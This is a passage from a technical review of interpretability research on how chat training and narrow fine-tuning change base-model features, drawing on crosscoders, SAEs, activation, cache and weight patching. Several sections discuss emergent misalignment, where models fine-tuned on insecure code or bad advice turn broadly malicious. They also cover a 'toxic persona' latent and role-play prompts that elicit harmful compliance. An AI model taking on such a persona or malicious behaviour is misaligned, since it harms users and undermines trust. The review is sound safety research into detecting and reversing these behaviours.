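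Chopra also reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts features mostly in early layers, with 30 at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But the method takes the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change, so these counts reflect three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The similarities in the table suggest the opposite, because they show that safety training changed the latents much more at layer 22 than at layer 7.

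### Supervised training and reinforcement learning

How many base-model features a chat model reuses may depend on the kind of fine-tuning. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* compares supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, applied separately to two base models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B. With either method, most crosscoder features were shared between the base and tuned models. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features specific to the tuned model and left a noticeable number specific to the base model, while reinforcement learning produced few of either.

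The models' abilities followed the same pattern. Qwen2.5-7B's score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, fell from 77.6 to 30.1 after supervised training but only to 76.1 after reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that supervised training discards more of the base model. However, the crosscoders used the L1 penalty, so some of the extra features identified as base-only after supervised training may not really be base-only.

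The study also looked at questions that only the trained model answered correctly. On these questions, 50 features in the 4B model and 16 in the 7B model were more active after reinforcement learning. Forcing these features on in the base models corrected between 12.5% and 56% of the answers, depending on the model and test. Switching them off in the trained models made 14% to 46% of the answers wrong. The researchers conclude that the base models already had the necessary knowledge but did not activate the right features.

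But the base model had got all of these questions wrong and the trained model had got them all right, so any disturbance could only raise the base model's score and lower the trained model's. Most of the questions have four or five possible answers, so a base model that switched to another answer at random would be right a quarter to a third of the time. Forcing on the same number of randomly chosen features would show how much of the gain depends on these particular ones.

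### Whether fine-tuning can create a feature

There is also a theoretical argument for repurposing. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified network in which post-training can change the strength of features that pretraining has already produced but can't create new ones.

The reason is easiest to see with a single feature. Suppose its strength is $ab$, where $a$ is a weight in the first layer and $b$ a weight in the second, and training tries to bring the strength to a target $s$. The loss and its gradients are

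$$L = (ab - s)^2 \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = 2b(ab - s) \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = 2a(ab - s)$$

Each weight's gradient contains the other weight as a factor. If both weights are zero, both gradients are zero, so training never changes either weight, however large $s$ is. The model then has to fit the new data by altering features it also uses for other tasks, which makes it worse at those tasks.

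The result depends on strong assumptions. The network has two layers and no activation functions, and it learns by minimizing squared error. The pretraining, post-training and later fine-tuning tasks all share the same feature directions and differ only in how strong each feature is, so each feature develops independently of the others. The analysis of post-training also starts from an idealized network in which unlearned features are exactly zero.

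This last assumption matters most. In the example above, take a target of 1, a learning rate of 0.1, and starting weights of 0.01 instead of 0. The feature's strength starts at 0.0001, which a researcher would hardly detect, yet it passes 0.9 within about 30 training steps. Feng and colleagues show only that unlearned features end up close to zero in their own analysis of pretraining. A real language model has many weights that could supply a small initial signal, so the theorem doesn't rule out chat training producing new features.

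Their experiments on language models test a related claim about how long skills last. They pretrained models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, both with and without some of the post-training data mixed in. When they post-trained the smaller model to convergence, this early exposure made almost no difference to how well it learned the new material. But the exposed models forgot less of that material during later fine-tuning on other data. In OLMo-2-7B, an existing open model, forgetting was about four times lower for training examples already familiar to the base model than for unfamiliar ones. These results fit the theory but do not show which features the models used.

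In the same simplified network, a feature that the later fine-tuning data never activate has zero gradient, so its strength stays the same. A feature for old forum signatures, for example, would not be deleted just because the chat data contain no such signatures. Many real training runs also shrink all weights slightly at every step, which could slowly weaken an unused feature. But if the theory is roughly right, the features most at risk of removal are those that the fine-tuning data activate and that need a different strength to fit those data.

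## Can the weakening of a feature cause a new behaviour?

Most of the experiments on repurposing tested features that became more active after fine-tuning. The best evidence on features that became less active comes from OpenAI. Restoring a single weakened feature almost eliminated the malicious behaviour of some fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o. Suppressing many such features in the original model had little effect, so weakening them seems to allow the behaviour but not to be enough to cause it. The fine-tuning also started from a chat model, not a base model, so these results don't show that ordinary chat training works the same way.

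### The features that bad advice weakens

Emergent misalignment is a side effect of fine-tuning a model on harmful examples from one narrow subject: the model starts to behave maliciously on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code led it to call for enslaving humans.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the features responsible. They fine-tuned the released GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of either insecure code or bad advice in one field, such as health or car repair. Their SAE, which had about 2 million latents, was trained on activations from a middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran it on the chat model before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that might draw out malicious answers, and ranked the latents by how much their activations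 rose.

Wang and colleagues then steered with the top 1,000 latents. The ten strongest made the original GPT-4o misaligned when added, and made the fine-tuned models less misaligned when subtracted. They call the strongest one the "toxic persona" latent, because in web text it activates mostly on quotations from morally questionable characters.

In OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (December 2025), co-author Tom Dupré la Tour examined the other end of the ranking, the 1,000 latents whose activations had fallen most. He added each one back to the misaligned models separately, at every token, using a vector 0.4 times as long as the median residual stream vector.

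Of the ten latents that best restored good behaviour, two fire on answers in question-and-answer text and five on explanations or advice. The other three, which include one for sad news and one for legal and financial jargon, are less obviously connected to being a good assistant.

Adding the latent whose activation had fallen most worked best. It brought misalignment below 1% across the misaligned models, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Every other restoring latent made the answers less coherent. Dupré la Tour calls the latent that worked best the "assistant persona" feature. In web text, it fires on instructional writing whose tone reminds Dupré la Tour of ChatGPT. In conversations, it fires most strongly at the end of the marker that opens the assistant's turn, where it is more active than any other latent.

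Chat training seems to have repurposed a base-model feature for explanatory text here, and fine-tuning on bad advice then weakened it. Later layers can still use the feature, since they respond when a researcher adds it back. But the researchers didn't examine the weights, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning damaged the neurons that write the feature or stopped triggering them.

### Why restoring a feature does more than lowering it

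Dupré la Tour also subtracted the weakened latents from the healthy GPT-4o. Many of the latents that best restored good behaviour had only a limited ability to make the healthy model misaligned, whereas the misaligned persona latents could both cause misalignment and reverse it. OpenAI interprets this to mean that the persona latents drive misalignment and the assistant latents protect against it.

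Wang and colleagues had independent evidence that the toxic persona feature is a cause of the new behaviour. Adding it to the original GPT-4o, without any training, improved the model's predictions of all the bad-advice datasets and worsened its predictions of almost all the good-advice ones. Training on bad advice therefore directly favours raising this feature.

A toy example shows how the two roles could produce the asymmetry. Suppose a model misbehaves when its driver signal exceeds its protective signal by more than 1, and later layers treat any negative protective signal as 0.

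| Model | Driver | Protection | Difference | Misbehaves? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 5 | −4 | no |
| After bad advice | 4 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| After bad advice, protection restored | 4 | 5 | −1 | no |
| Healthy, protection deleted | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| Healthy, driver raised as much as by bad advice | 4 | 5 | −1 | no |
| Healthy, driver steered much higher | 8 | 5 | 3 | yes |

In this example, the bad behaviour after fine-tuning requires both a weaker protective feature and a stronger driver. The model would have behaved well if it had kept the protection, but deleting the protection completely doesn't cause the behaviour by itself. Steering the driver alone can cause it, but only because steering can raise the driver further than fine-tuning did.

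The real experiment is less conclusive because it gave the latents a fixed push, which may have added far more than fine-tuning took away, instead of restoring them to their old strength. Suppose bad advice had raised the driver to 8 and lowered protection only from 5 to 4.5. Restoring the lost 0.5 would leave a difference of 3, so the model would still misbehave. Adding 5 to protection would bring the difference to −1.5 and make the model behave well, even though the lost protection had hardly mattered. The same problem arose when Lee and colleagues amplified GPT-2's toxic neurons.

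The asymmetry could also be weaker than it looks, because Dupré la Tour lowered the latents one at a time, and the others may have kept preventing the new behaviour. Lowering them all together, each by as much as fine-tuning lowered it, would better test whether weakening them is enough to cause that behaviour.

Another result from Wang and colleagues suggests that a feature that drives misbehaviour can stay more active than it originally was without causing much misbehaviour. They retrained the insecure-code model on correct health advice, and within 35 training steps its misalignment fell to 0.5%. The toxic persona latent became less active but stayed above its original level. This fits the idea that other features can counteract such a feature, though the latent may simply have become too weak to cause much misbehaviour.

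### The same pattern in open models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in four open chat models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and a control copy on good advice in the same field. Comparing the two copies cancels out changes that come only from the field. The copies trained on harmful advice gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, while the control copies almost never did.

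Features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), sarcasm and manipulation became more active. Features for refusals, crisis support, empathy and the assistant's identity became less active. Vetter and colleagues then added single weakened features back. These are their best results for the models trained on bad medical advice, with the recovered fraction measured against the control copy:

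| Model | Restored feature | Misaligned answers before | After | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | the assistant stating its role | 22.9% | 1.7% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% | 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% | 95% |

Polite uncertainty works as well as the assistant's identity, so perhaps any strong push toward the way an assistant normally talks is enough, whether or not the loss of that particular feature caused the problem. Vetter and colleagues tested whether random features make healthy models misaligned, and found that they almost never do. This control didn't measure how often a random feature would restore good behaviour.

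The features that drive misalignment are less clear-cut in these models than in GPT-4o. Adding a "Machiavellian strategist" latent to the healthy Qwen model made 16% of its answers misaligned, more than any other latent did. Yet subtracting it from the Qwen model trained on bad legal advice lowered misalignment only from 21.3% to 17.9%. A feature that can cause misalignment may therefore not be the one through which fine-tuning caused it.

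*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) also supports pre-existing drivers. It extracts a set of persona directions before any misaligned model exists and compares their effects with those of random directions.

Emergent misalignment also seems unlikely to require the loss of refusal features. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiments on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. This version became about as misaligned as the ordinary one, so emergent misalignment doesn't depend on undoing safety training.

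### Moving a healthy model away from its assistant persona

In a related test on healthy chat models, weakening the assistant persona had a large effect, mainly on who the model claimed to be. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 characters. They subtracted the average activations for these characters from the activations when the model answered as itself. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, points from other characters toward the default assistant.

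Steering away from the assistant made all three models more likely to take on another identity. When Qwen was told that it was an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. Lu and colleagues also used prompts that tell the model to play a character who would comply with harmful requests. These prompts already succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, and steering away from the assistant raised that rate only slightly.

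Their other measurements suggest that harmful answers depend on the new character as well as on the loss of the old one. Qwen models tended to answer more harmful questions when playing characters further from the assistant, with correlations of roughly 0.4 to 0.5 across the experiments. But "demon" gave more harmful answers than "angel" at about the same distance. This fits the division into protective and driving features, in which weakening the assistant makes room for another persona, which then determines how the model behaves.

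Lu and colleagues also developed a gentler way to restore the assistant, which they call activation capping:

$$h \leftarrow h - v \cdot \min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream, $v$ is the Assistant Axis and $\tau$ is roughly the usual value of $h \cdot v$ when the model answers as itself. Suppose $v$ has length 1 and $\tau$ is 2. If $h \cdot v$ is 0.5, the formula adds $1.5v$ to $h$, which raises $h \cdot v$ to 2. If $h \cdot v$ is already 3, $h$ stays the same. Applying the formula across 8 layers of Qwen and 16 of Llama cut harmful answers to the persona prompts by nearly 60% without making the models less capable.

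Capping avoids much of the problem with a fixed push because it restores only what is missing. However, these models had been moved away from the assistant by prompts rather than fine-tuning. Capping the assistant persona latent at its old level in the misaligned GPT-4o models would show more directly how much its weakening contributed to their misalignment.

### Why narrow fine-tunes may be poor stand-ins for chat training

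Both OpenAI experiments compare a chat model with the same model after brief fine-tuning on bad examples. Chat training starts from a base model, takes much longer and covers far more subjects. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the breadth of training affects how fine-tuning changes a model's activations.

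They examined 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, six of them with emergent misalignment. For each one, they measured the average difference between its activations and the starting model's over the first five tokens of 10,000 web texts. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding this difference to the fine-tuned model's activations made it write text that resembled its training data. In a model trained on risky financial advice, the difference corresponded to tokens such as "stocks" and "investments". An AI agent that saw these results identified the general purpose of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that could only question the models, up to 50 times each.

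Minder and colleagues attribute these traces to overfitting. If every training example is about finance, a model can improve its predictions by representing finance whatever the text. To test this, they took models trained on documents about invented facts and replaced their activations along the average difference with those of the starting model. This made the models worse at predicting their training documents. It made the Qwen and Llama models better at predicting ordinary web text, but not the Gemma model.

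The researchers found no clear trace of chat training when they used the same method to compare the base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. When they compared a base model with a chat model that had also received narrow training, the agent still identified the narrow training about as well as before. Narrow training on similar documents can therefore leave a clearer trace than all of chat training.

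This makes it risky to generalize from the assistant persona latent. Adding a single vector at every token is well suited to reversing a shift that is present at every token. Chat training may instead weaken many features slightly, each on different prompts, in which case no single latent would undo it. But Raina and colleagues found a nearly constant shift after DPO on general data about helpfulness and harmlessness, so a single vector may also reverse some broader training. Even then, we may not be able to tell from the shift what the training was about.

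The criticism applies less to emergent misalignment. When Minder and colleagues mixed unrelated chat data into the bad advice, the traces became weaker but the models remained misaligned. Dupré la Tour's use of control models should also have removed some of the shifts caused by the subject alone. But Wang and colleagues caution that their comparison was relatively easy, because brief fine-tuning leaves most of the model's representations similar. After longer training, an SAE trained on the original model might no longer describe the new one well.

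### Lost calibration, lost variety and denials of inner states

Overconfidence in chat models may be a new behaviour caused by the weakening of base-model features. A model is well calibrated if, for example, answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but instruction tuning and training on human feedback make them less so, even when accuracy improves. This evidence comes from measuring behaviour, not from restoring a feature and seeing whether calibration returns.

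The explanations it offers don't require a lost feature. Most benchmarks score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so a model with a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly gains 0.25 points on average by guessing. Chat models are also more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. If training had deleted the features that represent uncertainty, we would expect overconfidence in both cases. The difference suggests that some information about uncertainty survives and that the model uses it differently depending on who appears to have given the answer.

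Chat models also often give less varied answers than base models, and a single change could cause both this and overconfidence without removing any feature. Suppose a base model gives two answers probabilities of 70% and 30%, and chat training doubles the difference between their logits. The odds go from $0.7/0.3 = 2.33$ to $2.33^2 = 5.44$, and the probabilities become 84% and 16%. If the first answer is right 70% of the time, the model is now overconfident. If both are acceptable openings for a story, the rarer one now appears about half as often. To show that a lost feature was responsible, a researcher would have to restore it at its base-model strength and recover the original probabilities across many questions.

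In *Alignment is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) swapped whole layers of activations between a base model and its preference-trained version, and found that changes in only a few layers predicted gains in reward on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. This could help locate a change in preferences, but it doesn't show whether the same layers affect calibration or variety.

Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that chat models deny having feelings or experiences more because the assistant persona actively suppresses first-person accounts of experience than because fine-tuning weakened the base-model features used for them, though such weakening might also have occurred. When steered away from the persona, chat models, especially Qwen, invented a birthplace or years of work experience, so they can still produce such accounts. Their activations also moved away from the persona without steering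 when users demanded descriptions of what the model experiences.

But the steering prompts assigned the models roles such as economist or lawyer, and the questions were about names and origins. A model that invents a childhood in São Paulo is playing a human character, which may have little to do with why it normally denies having feelings. A closer test would use questions about feelings, without assigning a role, and compare the effect of weakening the assistant persona with that of restoring whatever features the base model activates on the same questions.

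## What does swapping activations or weights between the two models show?

In the steering experiments on misaligned models, researchers chose how much to change a feature, and may have changed it much more than fine-tuning did. Copying activations or weights from one model into the other avoids that choice. These swaps suggest that narrow fine-tuning often creates a new behavior by changing how a model represents the prompt, and that the original weights can then produce the behavior from that representation. In real pairs of base and chat models, the later layers have changed too, and their changes work best on the chat model's own activations.

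### What each direction tests

Copying a chat model's activation into the base model tests whether the changed activation is sufficient for the new behaviour. Copying the base model's activation into the chat model tests whether the change is necessary. These tests can give different results. Suppose a model refuses whenever either of two neurons fires, and fine-tuning made both fire where neither did before. Copying either activation into the base model produces a refusal, so each is sufficient. Copying the base model's zero into either neuron of the chat model changes nothing, because the other neuron still fires. If refusal requires both neurons, copying one activation into the base model has no effect, but copying one zero into the chat model stops the refusal.

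Copying the chat model's weaker activation of a removed or bypassed feature into the base model tests whether the loss is enough to change the behaviour. Copying the base model's activation of that feature into the chat model tests whether the behaviour depends on the loss.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* to explain why training Llama-7B on arithmetic also made it better at tracking which object is in which box. Each prompt put seven objects in seven lettered boxes and then asked for the contents of one ("Box F contains the"). Llama-7B named the right object 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, did so 82% of the time.

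Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which move information between tokens separately. Prakash and colleagues found 72 heads in Llama-7B that could do the task with every other head's output set to its average. Some of these heads work out where in the prompt the right object is, and others pass that position on. A last group, the value fetchers, uses the position to copy the object's name to the end of the prompt. The same 72 heads reached 72% to 73% accuracy in the arithmetic models. Those models' own circuits had grown to 175 heads, which did the same jobs.

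When the researchers copied the value fetchers' outputs from either arithmetic model into Llama-7B, its accuracy rose to that of the arithmetic model. Copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also helped, but less. Llama-7B's remaining layers could therefore use the tuned heads' outputs, which is better evidence that fine-tuning improved an existing mechanism than that it created a new one.

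This doesn't show that fine-tuning improved the value fetchers themselves. Their output is nearly the answer, so an improvement anywhere earlier in the network would also improve it. Prakash and colleagues also patched in only one direction, so they did not test whether the arithmetic models rely on these improved outputs.

### Swapping what the model remembers of the prompt

In a transformer, earlier tokens affect later ones only through attention. Each attention layer computes a key and a value for every token, which are separate from the key and value vectors of an MLP neuron. The layer compares a later token's query vector with these keys to determine how much of each value that token receives. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. Researchers can swap this cache between the two models so that one reads the prompt and the other writes the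 answer.

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, tested this kind of swap with Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They call the starting models "base", but all three had already been instruction-tuned, so this report calls them "original". The experiment shows how a later round of training can change behaviour, but it can't show what chat training did to features from pretraining.

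For each model, they trained 12 versions with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. Four versions learned conventions: answering in German, writing without capitals, refusing harmless requests, and reasoning step by step when told to give only the answer. Another four learned dispositions, three from bad medical advice, risky financial advice or advice about extreme sports, and the fourth by learning to agree with false claims about geography. The last four learned capabilities: extracting records as JSON, turning English requests into a formal notation, transcribing the pronunciation of Georgian words, and doing the same for Hungarian words.

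Loos and Eberle swapped the key-value cache between the two models in both directions. They replaced the cache for all of the prompt except its last token, for the whole prompt, or for the prompt and everything written so far. In the last case, both models ran at every step. One chose the next token, and the other supplied the keys and values that later tokens would read.

After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5 gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, while the original model never did. When the original model used the tuned model's cache for the prompt and the answer, it gave misaligned answers 4.8% of the time. The recovered fraction is $4.8/7.2 = 0.67$, but this is only a rough estimate because the rates are so low. Misalignment mostly vanished when the tuned model used the original model's cache.

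Loos and Eberle sort the behaviours by whether the tuned model's cache is sufficient to produce them in the original model, and whether the tuned model relies on it:

| Tuned model's cache | Relied upon | Not relied upon |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | German, no capitals, refusal, misalignment, agreeing with false claims, step-by-step reasoning (Qwen models) | step-by-step reasoning (Llama) |
| Not sufficient | misalignment in Qwen models, when the swap leaves out the last prompt token | JSON extraction, formal notation, Georgian and Hungarian pronunciation |

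Conventions and dispositions thus mostly transfer with the cache, while capabilities mostly depend on the weights that generate the answer. But the habit of avoiding capitals transferred only about halfway in Qwen2.5, and one capability, tested by the pronunciation tasks, partly transferred. Performance on the other two capabilities also fell when the swap covered the answer as well as the prompt. In that condition, 17% to 41% of the formal notation answers collapsed into repetition, so at least some of that loss comes from a mismatch between the models.

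To find which tokens carry the behaviour, the researchers extended the swap one token at a time. After each extension they compared the patched model's next-token probabilities with those of both unpatched models:

$$s(k) = \frac{\bar D_{orig}(k)}{\bar D_{tuned}(k) + \bar D_{orig}(k)}$$

Here $\bar D_{orig}(k)$ and $\bar D_{tuned}(k)$ are the average KL divergences from the original and tuned models when the first $k$ positions come from the other model's cache. The score is 0 if the patched model matches the original and 1 if it matches the tuned model.

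The score jumped at a few positions and barely moved across most of the user's text. In Qwen2.5, the jumps came at parts of the system prompt and at the template tokens that mark turns, and the last token before the answer mattered most for dispositions. Qwen3.5 has no system prompt. When its original version used the tuned model's cache through the end of the user's text, the score for conventions and dispositions was still only 0.02 to 0.17, and almost all of the shift came from the few template tokens that followed the text. These tokens were the same in every training example, so fine-tuning could store a behavior there that would affect any answer. The crosscoder hybrid for Gemma 2 2B also got much of its effect from template tokens.

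The results suggest that these conventions and dispositions are mostly repurposed behaviour. The original model can already write German when asked, and its weights did so when given the tuned cache. However, the swap can't rule out a new feature that the old weights respond to. It also can't distinguish a removed feature from a bypassed one, because both are missing from the cache. When the cache isn't enough to produce the behaviour, as with the capabilities, the important change is in the computation during the answer, which could be a new skill or a change in how the model reads the prompt.

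How much a tuned model relies on its cache also depends on how developers train it. When given the original model's cache for all but the last prompt token, the German version of Qwen2.5 trained at the standard learning rate of $10^{-5}$ stopped answering in German. Versions trained at ten and twenty times that rate still used German 64% and 86% of the time. Training all the weights instead of using LoRA had about the same effect as raising the learning rate eightfold. At the highest learning rate used for full training, the tuned model used German in at least 97% of its answers, but the original model did so in only 21% when given the tuned model's cache.

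Chat training usually changes all the weights, so the habits it produces may be less concentrated in the cache than those in the main experiment. But some chat behaviour seems to depend on how the chat model processes the prompt. Loos and Eberle cite a study by Lin and colleagues in which most instruction-tuned models became more harmful when given the caches of their real base models.

### Early layers from one model, late layers from the other

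A cache swap divides the computation by token. Researchers can also divide it by layer, taking the residual stream from one model partway up and running it through the other model's remaining layers. In the toy example from the first section, the base model writes $2v$ to the stream and a later layer reads a value of 2 from it. If the boundary lies between the neuron and its reader, the four possible combinations give these readings:

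| Early layers | Late layers | Reading if bypassed or removed | Reading if unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| base | base | 2 | 2 |
| base | chat | 2 | 0 |
| chat | base | 0 | 2 |
| chat | chat | 0 | 0 |

This design separates features that the chat model's later layers no longer read from features that were bypassed or removed. Swapping residual-stream activations alone can't do this, because if the base model's activation has no effect in the chat model, the feature may be irrelevant to the behaviour or the later layers may have stopped reading it.

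Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran all four combinations on five pairs of base and chat models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, placing the boundary about 60% of the way up. For each of 600 prompts, Zhou let both models continue the text until they preferred different next tokens. The measure $Y$ is the logit of the chat model's token minus the logit of the base model's token. Replacing the base model's late layers with the chat model's changes it by

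$$\Delta_{base} = Y(\text{base},\text{chat}) - Y(\text{base},\text{base}) \qquad \Delta_{chat} = Y(\text{chat},\text{chat}) - Y(\text{chat},\text{base})$$

where the brackets give the source of the early layers and then of the late ones. The chat model's late layers added 0.76 to $Y$ on the base model's activations and 2.44 on the chat model's. The difference, $C = \Delta_{chat} - \Delta_{base}$, was 1.68 on average and positive in all five pairs. The swap made the chat model's token the top choice in 22% of cases on base activations and 51% on chat activations.

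A positive $C$ is not what we would expect if fine-tuning had mainly weakened old features in both halves of the network. Suppose the early layers write a feature at strength $e$ and the late layers read it at strength $r$, so that its effect is $er$. An old feature that favours the base model's token contributes $-er$ to $Y$, which gives

$$C = -(e_{chat} - e_{base})(r_{chat} - r_{base})$$

If fine-tuning lowers both strengths, both brackets are negative and $C$ is negative. A feature that favours the chat model's token contributes $+er$, so $C$ is positive if fine-tuning raises both strengths. Zhou's results therefore fit new or strengthened features with new or stronger readers.

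They don't rule out lost features, though. A feature that changed only in the early layers or only in the late ones adds nothing to $C$, however important it is. Lost features could also make $C$ positive through thresholds. For example, two old features might each be enough to block the chat model's token, and fine-tuning might have bypassed one and left the other unread. The token would then appear only when both halves came from the chat model.

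A positive $C$ could also arise because late layers work poorly on another model's activations. Zhou tested one version of this explanation by rotating each model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible, and $C$ stayed at about 1.6. Not every kind of training produces a large $C$. On mathematical prompts, the late layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, add 3.43 when run on the base model's activations and 3.28 when run on OpenMath2's own. Training the same base model further on code or biomedical text gave a $C$ near 0 on general prompts.

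Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical answers in one of four formats. One model in each pair learned to respond to ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other to made-up codes such as "::DAX::". $C$ was higher with the codes than with the ordinary instructions, by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Zhou suggests that the base model already represents a familiar request, while its early layers have to learn what a new code means. So two models can learn the same outputs while reusing old features to different degrees.

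Chaudhury swapped activations between the small model Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version at each layer in turn, using 80 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Copying the tuned model's activations into the base model shifted it toward the preferred answers, most strongly around the middle layers. At one layer, copying only the four main directions of the tuned activations worked about as well as copying the full activations. Copying the base model's activations into the tuned model changed little, which might mean that the tuned model doesn't rely on the change at any single layer.

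That result is hard to interpret. If the swap replaces the whole stream after the last layer, the tuned model should produce almost the base model's output. A small effect even there would mean that the two models barely differed on these answers. Chaudhury doesn't report how much of the gap between the models each swap closes. The paper also calls the tuned model preference-tuned in some places and supervised fine-tuned in another, so we can't tell which kind of training produced the effect.

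Swapping activations at single tokens suggests that chat models still use the base model's representations of facts. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models whether statements were true, using pairs such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". They copied the base model's activations for the true statement into the chat model while it processed the false one. This almost always moved the chat model's answer toward "true". Copying activations from the chat model into the base model often failed, so post-training seems to have added representations of facts that the base model can't use.

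For refusal, the pattern was reversed. A refusal direction from the chat model worked in the base model, but one from the base model had limited effect in the chat model. The chat model's later layers may no longer use the base model's direction, in which case it would count as unread. Or the base model's direction may have been a poor estimate, since base models refuse less consistently. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could add the base model's direction to the chat model's residual stream and run the result through the base model's late layers.

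### A feature that changed without carrying the improvement

Swapping a whole layer or cache doesn't show which features inside it matter. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about swapping only a feature one can name instead. In the study, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 36.3% of 1,074 questions such as "What month is four months after June?" The model represents the numbers involved as positions on circles. On a circle with period 10, for example, 3 and 13 share a position.

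Ordinary fine-tuning on the answers raised accuracy to 71.9% and made the circles cleaner. The researchers then trained another version only to clean up the circles for the starting month and for the number of months to add, without any training on the answers. It reached 73.3%, so the cleaner circles would seem to explain the improvement. But copying the cleaned-up positions from this version into the base model had almost no effect:

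| Copied into the base model at layer 18 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 36.3% |
| The named circles | 37.3% |
| The direction in which the two models differ most | 49.2% |
| The 16 directions in which they differ most | 68.9% |
| The 64 directions in which they differ most | 73.0% |
| 64 random directions | 37.2% |

Most of what the 16 directions carry is the sum of the two numbers. When Todd and colleagues replaced the activations along these directions with the average for all questions with the same sum, the base model still reached 60.5%. Averages for questions with the same number of months to add gave only 22.2%. Cleaner circles for the inputs had apparently produced a cleaner sum, which the model represents in other directions. The result was similar when they trained the model to break lines of text at a fixed width. Copying the named feature reduced the average error only from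 13.5 to 12.9 characters, compared with errors of 4.6 and 7.3 for the tuned models.

The circles still mattered for learning. Training the same number of randomly chosen planes toward ideal circles left the model at 28.4%, worse than before that training. The swap shows only that the improvement was no longer in the circles by layer 18.

Choosing directions by how much they changed has a weakness, as with the neurons that changed most during DPO. With enough directions, a researcher copies nearly the whole difference between the two models at that layer, including any improvement that passes through it. The 73.0% is therefore evidence of where the improvement passes, but not of what it consists of. Restoring a lost feature at that layer may fail even if its loss caused the behaviour, because by then the behaviour may depend on something computed from that feature.

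### Why swapping weights can locate the source

In the month experiment, the version that reached 73.3% had been trained only in the MLP of layer 4. Copying its activations at layer 18 recovered almost all of the improvement, although layer 18 has the same weights in both models. Because only layer 4 was trained, layer 18 must have been passing on a change that began there. Chat training usually changes every layer, so activation patching alone can't show whether a layer in a chat model produces a change or passes on one from an earlier layer.

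Swapping weights can show which component fine-tuning changed to produce a behavior, even when swapping activations points to an unchanged one. Suppose fine-tuning changes an early neuron so that it writes $2v$ in response to an instruction, and an unchanged attention head later copies $v$ to the end of the prompt. Copying the head's activation into the base model puts $v$ at the end of the prompt, so the head seems responsible for the behavior. Copying the head's weights has no effect, because they are the same in both models and the base model has no $v$ for the head to copy. Copying the neuron's weights makes the base model write $2v$, and its own head then copies $v$ to the end of the prompt.

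Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, compared the two kinds of swap on base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used instructions that a program can check, such as writing in capitals or avoiding commas. For each instruction, they found a direction in the tuned model's stream that separates prompts with the instruction from prompts without it, and measured how closely the stream at a chosen layer aligns with that direction. They then computed the recovered fraction on this measure for single attention heads and neurons, after copying either the component's activation or its weights into the base model. For the instruction to write in capitals, the activation swaps identified mainly attention heads in the middle layers, while the weight swaps identified neurons in early layers. Disabling a few of those heads made the tuned model much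 worse at following the instruction, but restoring them in the base model recovered little. The early neurons did better on both tests. When the researchers traced which neurons supply the heads, many were ones the weight swaps had already identified. The overlap was 78% for the best-matching head in the 3-billion-parameter model and 51% on average over the top 20 heads.

They also looked at which of a neuron's weights mattered. A gated neuron's key consists of two vectors. Searching by either vector found many of the same neurons as searching by key and value together, while searching by value alone did much worse. Of these partial searches, the one that used both key vectors found the neurons that brought back the most behaviour when restored. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught these models to follow instructions more by changing when neurons fire than by changing what they output.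 This suggests that fine-tuning repurposed existing neurons rather than creating new ones, at least for the six simple instructions tested.

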